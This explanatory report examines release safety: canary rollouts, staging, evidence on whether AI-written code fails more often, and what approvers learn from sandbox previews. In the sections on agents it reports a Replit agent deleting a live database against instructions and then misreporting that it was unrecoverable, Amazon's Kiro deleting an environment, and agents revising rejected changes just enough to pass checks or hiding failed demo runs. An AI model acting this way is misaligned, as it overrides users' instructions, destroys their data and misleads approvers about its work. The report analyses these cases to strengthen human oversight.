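Some faults appear only under rare conditions. Suppose a service that the shop depends on fails once a year. It has about a 1 in 17,500 chance of failing during any given 30-minute canary. Engineers can test this condition in every canary by cutting the connection to that service while the canary runs. This is fault injection, the main technique of chaos engineering.

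The review by Owotogbe and colleagues does not establish how many outages such experiments prevent. Their value for a particular fault is clearer, since an engineer who has watched a canary keep working after losing a connection knows that it can handle that fault, which a month of normal operation could not have shown.

### Which outages would a slower release have limited?

Three of the rollouts behind large outages showed no visible harm while they were under way, and the reason was different each time.

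At OpenAI in December 2024, cached addresses delayed the harm until the rollout was nearly finished. Waiting an hour after updating the first large cluster would have revealed it.

Microsoft's gateway fix ran worldwide for more than three months before the conditions that triggered its defect occurred together, and no practical canary release lasts that long. The faulty lines in Google Cloud's quota code never ran while the code was being rolled out, so only a slow release of the policy that triggered them would have helped.

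In several other outages, a change spread widely within minutes or hours and did harm soon after it arrived. Releasing the change to a small group first would have revealed the problem in each case.

| Outage | What spread quickly | What a first group would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, February 2012 (the failed repair) | A mismatched networking component | Virtual machines with no network connection |
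| Datadog, March 2023 | An automatic system update | Machines dropping off the network |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | New detection rules | Windows computers crashing |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Faulty metadata | Servers crashing after a short delay |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized data file | Error pages on the newer proxy |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | An emergency instruction | Errors within seconds |

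Azure Front Door had a canary group, but its health checks ran before the crash. For a canary group to help, the release must wait longer than a failure takes to appear before expanding to more servers.

Slower releases would have done little to prevent failures caused by expired certificates and leap days. They would also have done little at Kinesis, where all the servers crossed the thread limit together, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The flight plan that stopped the NATS system arrived five years after the original software, so no reasonable trial period would have included it.

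### Should teams give up staging?

Some engineers conclude that a separate staging environment is no longer worth having. Carroll and colleagues approvingly quote the view that the best simulation of production is production itself, but in their own method a new version gets only test requests until it has passed its tests. Charity Majors goes further and treats real customers' requests as a necessary part of testing.

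The main objection is that some systems cannot safely expose users to a fault. Google's example is a billing system, where artificial requests could charge real customers' cards. The team can skip the code that makes the charge, but that code then goes untested. Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. Paddo lists deleted database columns, sent emails, transferred money and mobile apps that customers have already installed. Switching a feature off does not help if the old code needs a column that the new version deleted.

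Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much harm a failure does. Coursera can tolerate some failed page loads because students can reload the page once the old version is back. A bank that pays the wrong person has to get the money back, and a hospital may not be able to undo the harm. These organisations may also be too small for a canary to receive many requests, so the trial can be less informative as well as more dangerous.

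Teams can sometimes avoid the choice by copying live requests to the new version and discarding its answers, a practice called traffic teeing. The shop could calculate every charge with both its old and new billing code, compare the results, and send only the old code's charges to the payment company. This tests the new code on real requests without charging anyone twice, but it doesn't test whether the new code can send charges correctly. Google adds that the two versions can interfere with each other. If they share a cache, the copied requests make the cache look more effective than it is.

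Both sides value testing before release. Davidovič and Beyer, who describe one of the largest canary systems in the world, write that canaries should not replace unit tests, integration tests or monitoring. Majors credits testing before release with catching most bugs. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a team should maintain a permanent copy of its whole system. Carroll and colleagues have the better case against this for a website whose faults are brief and easy to reverse. A team handling payments, medical records or a migration that can't be reversed still needs somewhere outside production to find dangerous mistakes first.

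That place can often be small, because engineers can divide many one-way changes into steps, most of which they can undo. Suppose the shop wants to replace a database column. It adds the new column, writes to both columns for several weeks, and moves one group of customers at a time to code that reads the new one. It can go back within minutes at any point before it deletes the old column. Only that deletion is final, so it is the step to rehearse on a copy of the database.

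## Do changes written by AI fail in production more often?

No study with a strong design has shown that AI-written changes are more likely to fail in production. In the best studies, the share of changes that engineers undo stays about the same or falls slightly as AI use grows, but this is an imperfect measure of failure. Because AI increases the number of changes, a team can have more failures even if each change is as safe as before.

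### How much code does AI write?

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits. Estimates of AI's share range from about 5% to more than 90%, mainly because the people measuring it counted different things.

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used the most direct method. Its data come from a company whose tools record which bytes a person typed and which an AI tool generated. The researchers, who work at Google, describe it as a large technology company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) relied on labels that a mid-sized maker of business software attaches to its own pull requests.

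Outsiders have to look for traces of AI use, such as a line naming an AI tool as co-author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts these traces in the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts them in 5,682 code repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages. Both counts are minimums, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) repeats a figure that Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, reported about itself in an investor filing.

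| Source | What the figure covers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Code in one company's major languages, March 2026 | 69% (29% in April 2025) |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests at one company, April 2026 | About 90% |
| Anthropic, in Amplifying | Its own code contributions, September 2026 | Over 90% |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Public pull requests at 224 organisations, end of the study | 17% |
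| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to critical open-source packages, July 2026 | 5.3% (0.5% in August 2025) |

Nobody outside Anthropic has audited its figure, and the first two rows rest on private data that outsiders cannot check.

Coding agents also start deployments. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task, for example by editing files and running commands. Guillermo Rauch, the head of the website-hosting company Vercel, said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of Vercel's roughly six million deployments a day, up from under 3% six months earlier, according to paddo. This is also a company's own figure. It includes previews, which are temporary copies of a website that show what a change would look like, so it doesn't measure how often agents change production.

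### What happened to failures when output doubled

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

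The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI use accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

To look for a drop in quality, the researchers counted reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts did not rise after they adopted AI. But the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, while the number of all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. If a team merged 100 changes a month, including 5 reverts, the same growth would bring it to 180 changes, including 7 reverts. The share would fall from 5% to 3.9%, but engineers would have to undo 7 changes a month instead of 5.

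After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written were nearly 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, probably because developers seldom need AI to write a revert, which can take a single click. This result does not show that engineers undo AI-written changes less often.

He and colleagues also checked whether a developer was more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. The differences were under one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. They acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

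The company's code review changed at the same time. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate could mean that automated review works well, or that people now notice fewer faults. The company also had unusually favourable conditions for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, so other companies may have had worse results.

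### A larger company and open-source projects

Tran and colleagues had far more data, 3.52 million changes, and examined C++ code in detail. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Customers don't see these failures, because the build happens before release. After release, engineers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones.

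The lower revert rate is the most direct evidence that AI-written changes are no worse in production, but it has other possible explanations. AI-written changes contained a higher proportion of new code, which may sit behind a feature flag or have few users at first. Reviewers also raised almost twice as many objections to them that had to be resolved before release, so the changes that reached production had been scrutinized more. Engineers can also end an outage without a revert, as Google did in June 2025 with its emergency switch.

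The researchers found one disadvantage in production. Over the year, the share of computing resources used by functions written mostly by AI grew faster than the share used by mostly human-written ones, by about 5% for processor time and 8% for memory. Such a small difference would be hard to notice in a staging environment, but it could matter on a service that already runs close to its limits.

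*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from coding agents with 2,275 from people in popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are probably safer than average. The data end in November 2025, so they do not cover the newest agents.

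### Why releases can fail more often when changes do not

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Using all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, increased commits by 180% and pull requests by about 150%, but releases by only 30%. They think human work, such as reviewing, holds back the later stages of development. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so the study does not measure failures in production.

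These figures suggest one way failures could become more common. If the number of pull requests grows 2.5 times and the number of releases grows 1.3 times, each release contains nearly twice as many pull requests on average (2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9). If each pull request had a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, these larger releases would be more likely to contain one.

| Pull requests in a release | Chance of at least one serious fault |
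|---|---|
| 10 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% |
| 19 | 1 − 0.99¹⁹ = 17.4% |

The failure rate per release rises by about 80%, although no pull request has become riskier. This is only an illustration, because the researchers measured individual developers and most releases combine the work of several people. A team could avoid the increase by releasing more often.

### Google's surveys of delivery stability

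This distinction matters for the surveys by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, because they measure stability by deployment. They use the share of deployments that fail and need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned repairs after an incident.

DORA's 2024 survey of about 3,000 people found that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% decrease in stability, according to TechTarget. It also found a 1.5% decrease in throughput (how much software teams deliver and how fast). In the 2025 survey of about 5,000 people, throughput rose with AI use, but Google Cloud (2025) reported that AI adoption still had "a negative relationship with software delivery stability". DORA had changed its method and gave effects in standard deviations, so readers can't tell from the two years' figures whether the relationship weakened.

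These surveys cover many more organisations than the field studies, but they are weaker evidence of whether AI causes failures. The same people report both their AI use and how stable their releases are. Teams under pressure to deliver may also use more AI and have more failures, without one causing the other. DORA has suggested that larger batches of changes could explain its 2024 result, which fits the calculation above.

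In 2026 DORA described an early period of instability as a normal part of adopting AI, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). It attributed the instability to the time teams need to learn, the effort of checking AI's output, and bottlenecks in testing and approval. That is plausible, but He and colleagues saw no such dip in their quality measures.

Few studies measure deployment failures directly. Alenezi's review of the evidence, *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), found only one published quasi-experiment (a comparison without random assignment) that covered all four of DORA's original measures. In that study, one team's share of failed changes fell from 14.3% to 8.7% after it began using AI. The study covered only 42 changes. If about half came before the switch, one failure would change either rate by nearly 5 percentage points, so the improvement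 amounts to about one fewer failure.

Alenezi then simulated software teams. In the simulation, AI-written code raised the failure rate by 7.9 percentage points in teams with weak testing and review, and by 1.5 points in teams with strong testing and review. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements. The simulation is more useful for planning research, since it suggests a study would need about 50 teams to detect an effect of the size it assumes.

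### Vendors' figures

The most alarming figures come from companies that sell tools for monitoring, testing or reviewing code, and these companies may sell more if customers worry about AI. New Relic, a monitoring company, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026, and paddo reports that 78% saw more production incidents traceable to AI-written code. This does not show that AI-written code fails at a higher rate. If AI writes three times as much of a company's code as it did a year earlier, the company should expect more incidents from that code even if its quality has improved.

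Qodo, which sells AI tools for code review, reports that one in four people in its survey had suffered a complete outage caused directly by AI-written code. That figure depends on respondents correctly judging the cause. Qodo also doesn't give the share who had suffered an outage caused by human-written code, which could well be higher.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed records from 22,000 developers. *AI Writes Most of Your Code Now. That's the Problem* reports Faros AI's findings that production incidents tripled and bugs rose by 54% when teams moved from low to high AI use. Changes merged without any review also rose by 31.3%, according to paddo. If 10% of changes had gone unreviewed before, about 13% would now. Records are better evidence than opinions, but teams that adopt AI heavily may also be growing fast or building new products, which could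 cause incidents too.

Opsera (2026), which sells software for managing releases, reports almost the opposite from data on more than 250,000 developers. Fewer bugs escaped into production with AI, although AI-written code had 15 to 18% more security vulnerabilities per line. Vendors' data therefore conflict even on the direction of the effect. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) reports that CodeRabbit, another seller of code-review tools, found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code across 470 pull requests. That count does not measure failures in production, since reviewers may catch the issues first.

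### Agents that changed production directly

Some well-known AI incidents did not involve a tested change. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming service. He wrote on social media that the agent had deleted his live database after he told it to stop making changes, and had then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically.

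The Financial Times reported a similar case at AWS, as described in The Pragmatic Engineer. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was human error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any tool could have caused the same interruption. The two accounts are compatible, because Kiro could delete the environment only if its permissions allowed it. The Pragmatic Engineer also holds engineers responsible for what their tools do.

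In early 2026, Amazon also held an internal meeting about a series of outages linked partly to AI-assisted changes, according to Qodo. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged that safeguards for AI coding tools were "not yet fully established". Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Outsiders cannot check Amazon's statement without its internal reports.

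The Replit and Kiro cases are weak evidence on whether AI writes worse code. A more realistic staging environment would not have helped, because the agents could act on live systems. The remedy is to give an agent credentials that work only in a test copy, and to require a person's approval before it gets any others. People and ordinary scripts need the same limits. At CircleCI in 2021, an update meant for staging removed networking software from production, and no AI agent was involved.

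The two kinds of failure also show up differently in data. If an agent deletes a database, there may be no pull request to revert, so He and colleagues could have missed such an event. A survey of "incidents caused by AI" may count the deletion together with ordinary bugs.

AI can also contribute to outages by adding load. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) links most of GitHub's five incidents in August 2026 to capacity limits as use of its AI tool Copilot and its automation service, Actions, grew. During a traffic peak on 17 August, up to 56% of requests failed, and a latent defect in how programs retried their requests made the overload worse. Actions runs ordinary tests as well as agents' work, so AI explains only part of that growth. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its November 2026 outage, according to NDTV Profit's *'Recovery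 Is Underway'* (2026).

### How far the data support a higher failure rate

The evidence that AI increases the number of failures is stronger than the evidence that it increases the failure rate. The two field studies that counted reverts found that the revert rate held steady or fell slightly while the volume of changes grew quickly. DORA's surveys point to less stability, but larger releases could explain that even if individual changes are no worse. Teams with weak tests and little review probably have a higher failure rate with AI, because they merge more code with the same few checks. That is a reasonable inference from DORA's results and the simulation, but nobody has measured it well.

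A better study would record who or what wrote each change and trace every production incident back to the change that caused it. None of these studies does both. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company that handles tens of thousands of changes a day and already has half of this data, because it links outages to individual changes.

The study would have to be large because incidents are rare. Suppose one human-written change in 1,000 causes an incident, and the true rate for AI-written changes is 30% higher. Researchers would need about 200,000 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. He and colleagues collected too few pull requests for this. A company that merges 20,000 changes a day, half of them written by AI, would have enough in about three weeks.

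## What can an approver conclude from a sandbox preview of an AI-generated change?

Nobody has reliably measured how often AI-written changes fail in production, so an approver has to judge each one largely from what the agent presents. This is usually a sandbox preview, which runs the change in an isolated environment and lets the approver inspect the results. A clean preview is good evidence that the code works under the sandbox's conditions, but weak evidence against harm caused by differences between the sandbox and production, which the sandbox could not have revealed.

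### What agents show their approvers

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine with a full desktop. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, an agent can start the software it has changed, click through it in a browser, and attach screenshots, videos and logs to its pull request. Nelle and Robbins report in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that agents working in these sandboxes create more than 30% of Cursor's own merged pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025) describes an agent that also tests web pages and adds screenshots to its pull requests.

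OpenAI's Codex works in a container that holds a copy of the team's code. When it finishes, it shows an answer and a diff, which lists the lines it changed. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the agent has no internet access by default, and the system removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work. These sensible precautions also stop the agent from testing its change against a live payment service. In replies to Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, several users complained that their applications could not run in the sandbox without a database and login details. Cursor's staff answered that teams can supply these during setup.

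The hosting company Netlify builds a preview deployment of a website whenever an agent's run changes a file (Netlify, *Deploy Previews*). Since March 2026 it has also shown the approver a screenshot of the site's main page (Netlify, *Deploy Preview screenshots in agent runs*, 2026). The online shop's main page would look the same whether the new delivery charge was right or wrong.

Previews can also include data. Neon, a database company, offers branches, which start with the structure and records of a parent database at one moment and store only later changes. Neon's *Create one branch per preview and per test run* recommends a separate, short-lived branch for each preview. Netlify gives every run by an AI agent its own branch and claims that this makes it "safe to let them ship work end-to-end". That claim is too strong because the branch protects live data while the agent experiments,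 but the change still has to run in production.

A change to servers or networks can come with an infrastructure plan. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that Terraform compares a team's files with Terraform's own record of what already exists, then lists everything it would create, change or destroy. In HashiCorp's example, adding one secret value makes Terraform destroy a component and create a new one. An approver who saw only the edited file could easily miss this. If the team saves the plan and applies the saved copy, Terraform makes only the listed changes.

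| Preview | What the approver can inspect | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's sandbox | Changed lines, test logs, screenshots, video | Live services, production's size and traffic |
| Preview deployment | A working copy of the website | Many simultaneous users |
| Database branch | The change applied to a copy of the records | Later records, production's load |
| Infrastructure plan | What Terraform would create, change or destroy | How the result behaves once it is running |

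Terraform plans also mark some values as "known after apply", and HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes plans that list changes which then do not happen. These gaps matter less than the fact that a plan doesn't show how the changed system will behave. An accurate plan for the telemetry service that brought down OpenAI in December 2024 would have listed a new program on every machine, but would not have shown that those programs would overload the control plane.

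### Proposals that separate planning from acting

Some AI safety researchers want to divide consequential work in a similar way. In Eric Drexler's open agency model, some AI models propose plans, others compare and criticise them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Equally capable models could fill all of these roles. The safety benefit is that an independent evaluator can read the plan and reject it before anyone acts on it.

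Drexler's evaluators need some way to learn what a plan would do before an agent carries it out. For a software change, the obvious way is a trial run in a sandbox, though Drexler does not discuss sandbox runs.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, relies on mathematical models instead of replicas. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and puts more money into tools for modelling and proof.

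Ammann describes planning tools whose guarantees would hold "relative to a formal model", so they have the same weakness as a pass in staging. A proof that a plan never overloads the shop's database can't be relied on if the model has the wrong capacity for the database. Similarly, CrowdStrike's checking program approved a faulty rule because its definitions file listed one field too many. Ammann's programme also includes run-time monitoring, which would check whether observations from the live system still fit the model. Like a canary, this could catch some of the errors the earlier check missed.

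### How much a pass lowers the risk

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, and 50 of them are harmful. Thirty have code faults, which would do harm anywhere, and the other 20 have environment faults, which do harm only because production differs from the sandbox. The sandbox catches 80% of the code faults and none of the environment faults, and it never rejects a sound change.

| What the sandbox catches | Changes that pass | Harmful changes among them | Share harmful |
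|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 80% of code faults | 976 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 2.7% |
| All code faults | 970 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 2.1% |
| 80% of code faults, 30% of environment faults | 970 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 2.1% |

The preview nearly halves the risk, so it is well worth having. But perfect detection of code faults would still leave 20 harmful changes with environment faults, which more tests of the same kind cannot catch. Catching six of these would reduce the risk as much as perfecting the tests for code faults.

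These numbers are invented, and no study gives the real split between code faults and environment faults. The split also varies with the type of change. Nearly all the faults in a batch of page layout changes would be code faults, while a batch of cluster settings changes could have mostly environment faults.

### Why AI may weaken a pass

The same arithmetic applies to changes that people write. With AI there are further reasons for caution, some better supported than others.

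The calculation assumes that the team throws rejected changes away, but coding agents revise them and try again. OpenAI writes that Codex "iteratively runs tests until passing results are achieved". Cursor's agents respond up to ten times when automated checks fail on a pull request. Suppose an agent gets the 24 rejected changes back, repairs 18, and alters the other six just enough to pass but leaves them harmful. All 1,000 changes now pass, and 32 of them (3.2%) are harmful, compared with 26 (2.6%) if the agent had repaired all 24.

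Agents' repeated attempts are well documented, but how often they end in a false repair is conjecture. People also revise their code until it passes. An approver would learn something from the number of failed attempts, but may see only the final attempt. Cursor explains that an agent records its demonstration video after its own checks have succeeded, and that if the demonstration fails, the agent discards the recording, tries to fix the problem and records again. An intermittent fault that appears in half of all runs could therefore still end in a clean video, often by the second or third recording.

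There is better evidence that agents rely on stand-ins, such as mocks in tests. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They identified mocks by the names in the code, and 94 of the 100 they checked by hand were correct. Some of the other commits probably also involved AI that left no trace, so the real difference could be larger.

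Hora and Robbes did not test whether the agents' mocks were wrong. An agent could plausibly build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the mock, but this is conjecture. For example, it could write delivery code that expects an empty list when an address service finds nothing, and a mock that returns one. The test would then pass even if the real service returns an error. People who test their own code can make the same mistake. Chrome for Developers' *How P2ER built a high-trust environment for agentic coding* describes a web agency where mock data often hid faults that a human tester would have found immediately.

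Agents also produce more changes than people can review carefully. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* reports that detectable agent-made pull requests rose from under 1% of all pull requests in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026, across 65,000 organisations. Greptile sells automated code review, so it benefits from this trend. Cursor advertises its videos as a way to "review in seconds".

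How this affects safety is uncertain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as output grew, but the revert rate did not rise. Even so, if reviewers caught half of the harmful changes they looked at, about 14 of the 26 would reach production at the company's earlier review rate of 89%, and about 17 at its later rate of 68%.

### When the agent acts again on the live system

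A pull request contains a fixed change, so the team can merge the same code that the agent tested. But an operations agent, which might restart servers or restore data, can decide what to do when it reaches the live system. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, gives the agent 19 tools for inspecting and changing a running system and calls on it at regular intervals while faults continue to appear. An approver who has watched an agent handle a fault in a sandbox has seen one example of its behaviour, and the agent may do something different in production.

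The same action can become wrong if the system changes before the agent acts. Suppose an agent reads that a saved copy of the shop's prices has passed its checks and decides to publish it, but a later check finds an error in the copy before the agent does so.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen operations, such as publishing data or granting someone access. They changed the system after the agent had read it but before the agent acted. Some of these changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless. The researchers then compared checks that ran at the moment of the agent's change to the database.

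| Check at the moment of writing | Unsafe writes | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | None |
| Has anything in the system changed? | None | 100% |
| Has this record changed since the agent read it? | None | 80% |
| Do the stated safety conditions still hold? | None | None |

Checking the conditions in a separate step just before writing did no better than not checking, because the researchers forced the change into the gap between the two steps. For the same reason, 45.5% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The last check's perfect result in the table covers only conditions that somebody had written down. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions, all five got past it.

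The check for whether a record had changed also depended on where the record's version number came from. In a replay with three small AI models, using the number supplied by the model let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software stored the number instead. The approval system should therefore keep its own record of what the agent read.

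Human approvals go out of date in the same way. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that runtime checks on language models judge an action when they run, but don't estimate how long the approval will stay valid as the system changes. HashiCorp similarly advises engineers to check the final plan again before applying it, because other changes can alter the effect of an earlier plan.

### How AI could make previews better

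AI can also strengthen a preview, most obviously by writing more tests. In Hora and Robbes's data, 23% of agents' commits added or changed tests, compared with 13% of other commits. Agents could try far more sequences of events than a person would. If each test took ten seconds, one machine could run all 512 three-event sequences in the calculation based on Yuan and colleagues' study in about 85 minutes. The 512,000 sequences that include variants would take 59 days on one machine or about 14 hours on 100 machines. Tests like these might have found the Hadoop failure.

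Sandboxes can also become more like production. A database branch taken from production would include all 50 of the shop's customers without postcodes, whom a 1% sample would probably miss. If the team uses the masked branches that Neon also offers, the tests could again lose the short and accented surnames. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) criticises other benchmarks for using toy environments. Each of its 20 tasks runs a real open-source application on a temporary cluster with injected faults and sustained load. People built these tasks, but they show that a temporary sandbox can be busy and faulty.

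An agent could also compare a proposed change with thousands of past incidents. Datadog, for example, had published a detailed account of its 2023 outage well before nearly the same failure hit Heroku and OpenAI. An agent with access to that account could have warned both companies to turn off automatic updates. It is still unclear whether agents can do this reliably without overwhelming engineers with false warnings.

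P2ER went from weekly releases to several a day after it gave its agents browser checks. This shows that better previews can speed up a team, but not that the team's changes fail less often.

Approvers have the most reason to rely on previews for code faults, where more tests could bring the harmful share close to the 2.1% in the table. Realistic replicas and incident searches could lower that share further because they address environment faults. But they can't supply a policy record that nobody has written yet or an unusual mix of traffic that nobody expects. If an agent builds the replica from its own understanding of production, the replica will also omit whatever the agent doesn't know about.

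### A rule for approval

The outages in the record suggest a rule with four requirements:

1. The preview comes with a list of what it did not reproduce.
2. The team sorts the change by how easily it can undo it and how much it can affect at once.
3. The change goes live under limits that software enforces.
4. Somebody has already tested the way back.

The list should cover configuration, size, traffic, data, dates, connected systems and starting state. The sandbox software can fill in much of it automatically, such as the number of servers, the mocks the tests used and the system date. That is safer than relying on the agent to report what it left out, because it may miss something. Several incidents in 2026 involved test environments that turned out to be connected to live systems, so the team also has to check that the sandbox is isolated.

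Sorting lets a team spend its time where a pass means least.

| | Affects little at once | Affects a lot at once |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Correcting the text of one page: release after a clean preview | Changing the text on every page: release gradually |
| Hard to undo | Deleting one old account: a person approves it | Deleting a database column: a person approves it after a rehearsal on a copy |

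*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a similar design for security work. Its agent may act alone only if the action is reversible, such as isolating an email, and needs a person's permission to wipe data. The system first tries each containment action in a replica of the network, and the agent must attach a script to reverse it. The script is a good start, but nobody can be sure it works until someone has run it.

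In the illustration, suppose the team puts 200 of the 1,000 changes in a high-risk group, which contains all 20 environment faults and five of the code faults. After the sandbox catches 80% of the code faults, 780 low-risk changes pass, five of them harmful (0.6%), and 196 high-risk changes pass, 21 of them harmful (10.7%). At half an hour each, reviewing the high-risk changes that passed takes about 100 hours, compared with nearly 500 for all the changes that passed. Real sorting would be less accurate and would put a few environment faults in the low-risk group.

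The limits on a live change should hold even if the agent misbehaves. In SRE-Marathon, a separate layer checks the target of each change, caps how much an agent can do in one turn, and records forbidden attempts. A change that is fixed in advance should be deployed exactly as the approver saw it. A saved Terraform plan works this way, and HashiCorp's hosted service applies it only after someone confirms it. If the agent chooses its actions live, software should check the safety conditions at the moment of each action. A canary group helps in both cases, although it will usually miss rare faults.

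*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could undo outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion. Restoring the agent can also make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent restored from a checkpoint may send a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the server treats as new. If the shop's agent had already refunded a customer £20, it could refund her again. One remedy is to hold outgoing requests in a queue until software has checked them, and to record which ones have gone out.

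### Testing the rule on two outages

No AI agent made either of these changes, but the rule applies regardless of who wrote the change. Any rule looks better in hindsight, so the test is whether someone following this one beforehand would have had a reason to act differently.

At OpenAI in December 2024, the list would have included the new telemetry service's load on the control plane of a large cluster, which no test had measured. The service was going to every cluster within an hour, so it belonged in the group of changes that affect a lot at once. It looked easy to undo, because engineers only had to delete it. Testing the deletion while the control plane was overloaded would have shown that they couldn't. A gradual rollout that began with one large cluster, with engineers watching its control plane, would very probably have limited the outage to that cluster.

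The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 is a harder case. The list would have included the test labs' weaker servers and different mix of traffic, which might have prompted a load test on the newest servers. But the gateway fix had already gone through a gradual rollout without trouble, so a live limit on the release would not have caught the defect. A rollback that engineers had tested in July would have been of little use by November.

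For the rule to help in a case like this, the team would have to keep testing its recovery procedure for as long as the code remains in use, including how to restart frozen servers under load. Even then, the rule would probably have shortened the outage without preventing it.
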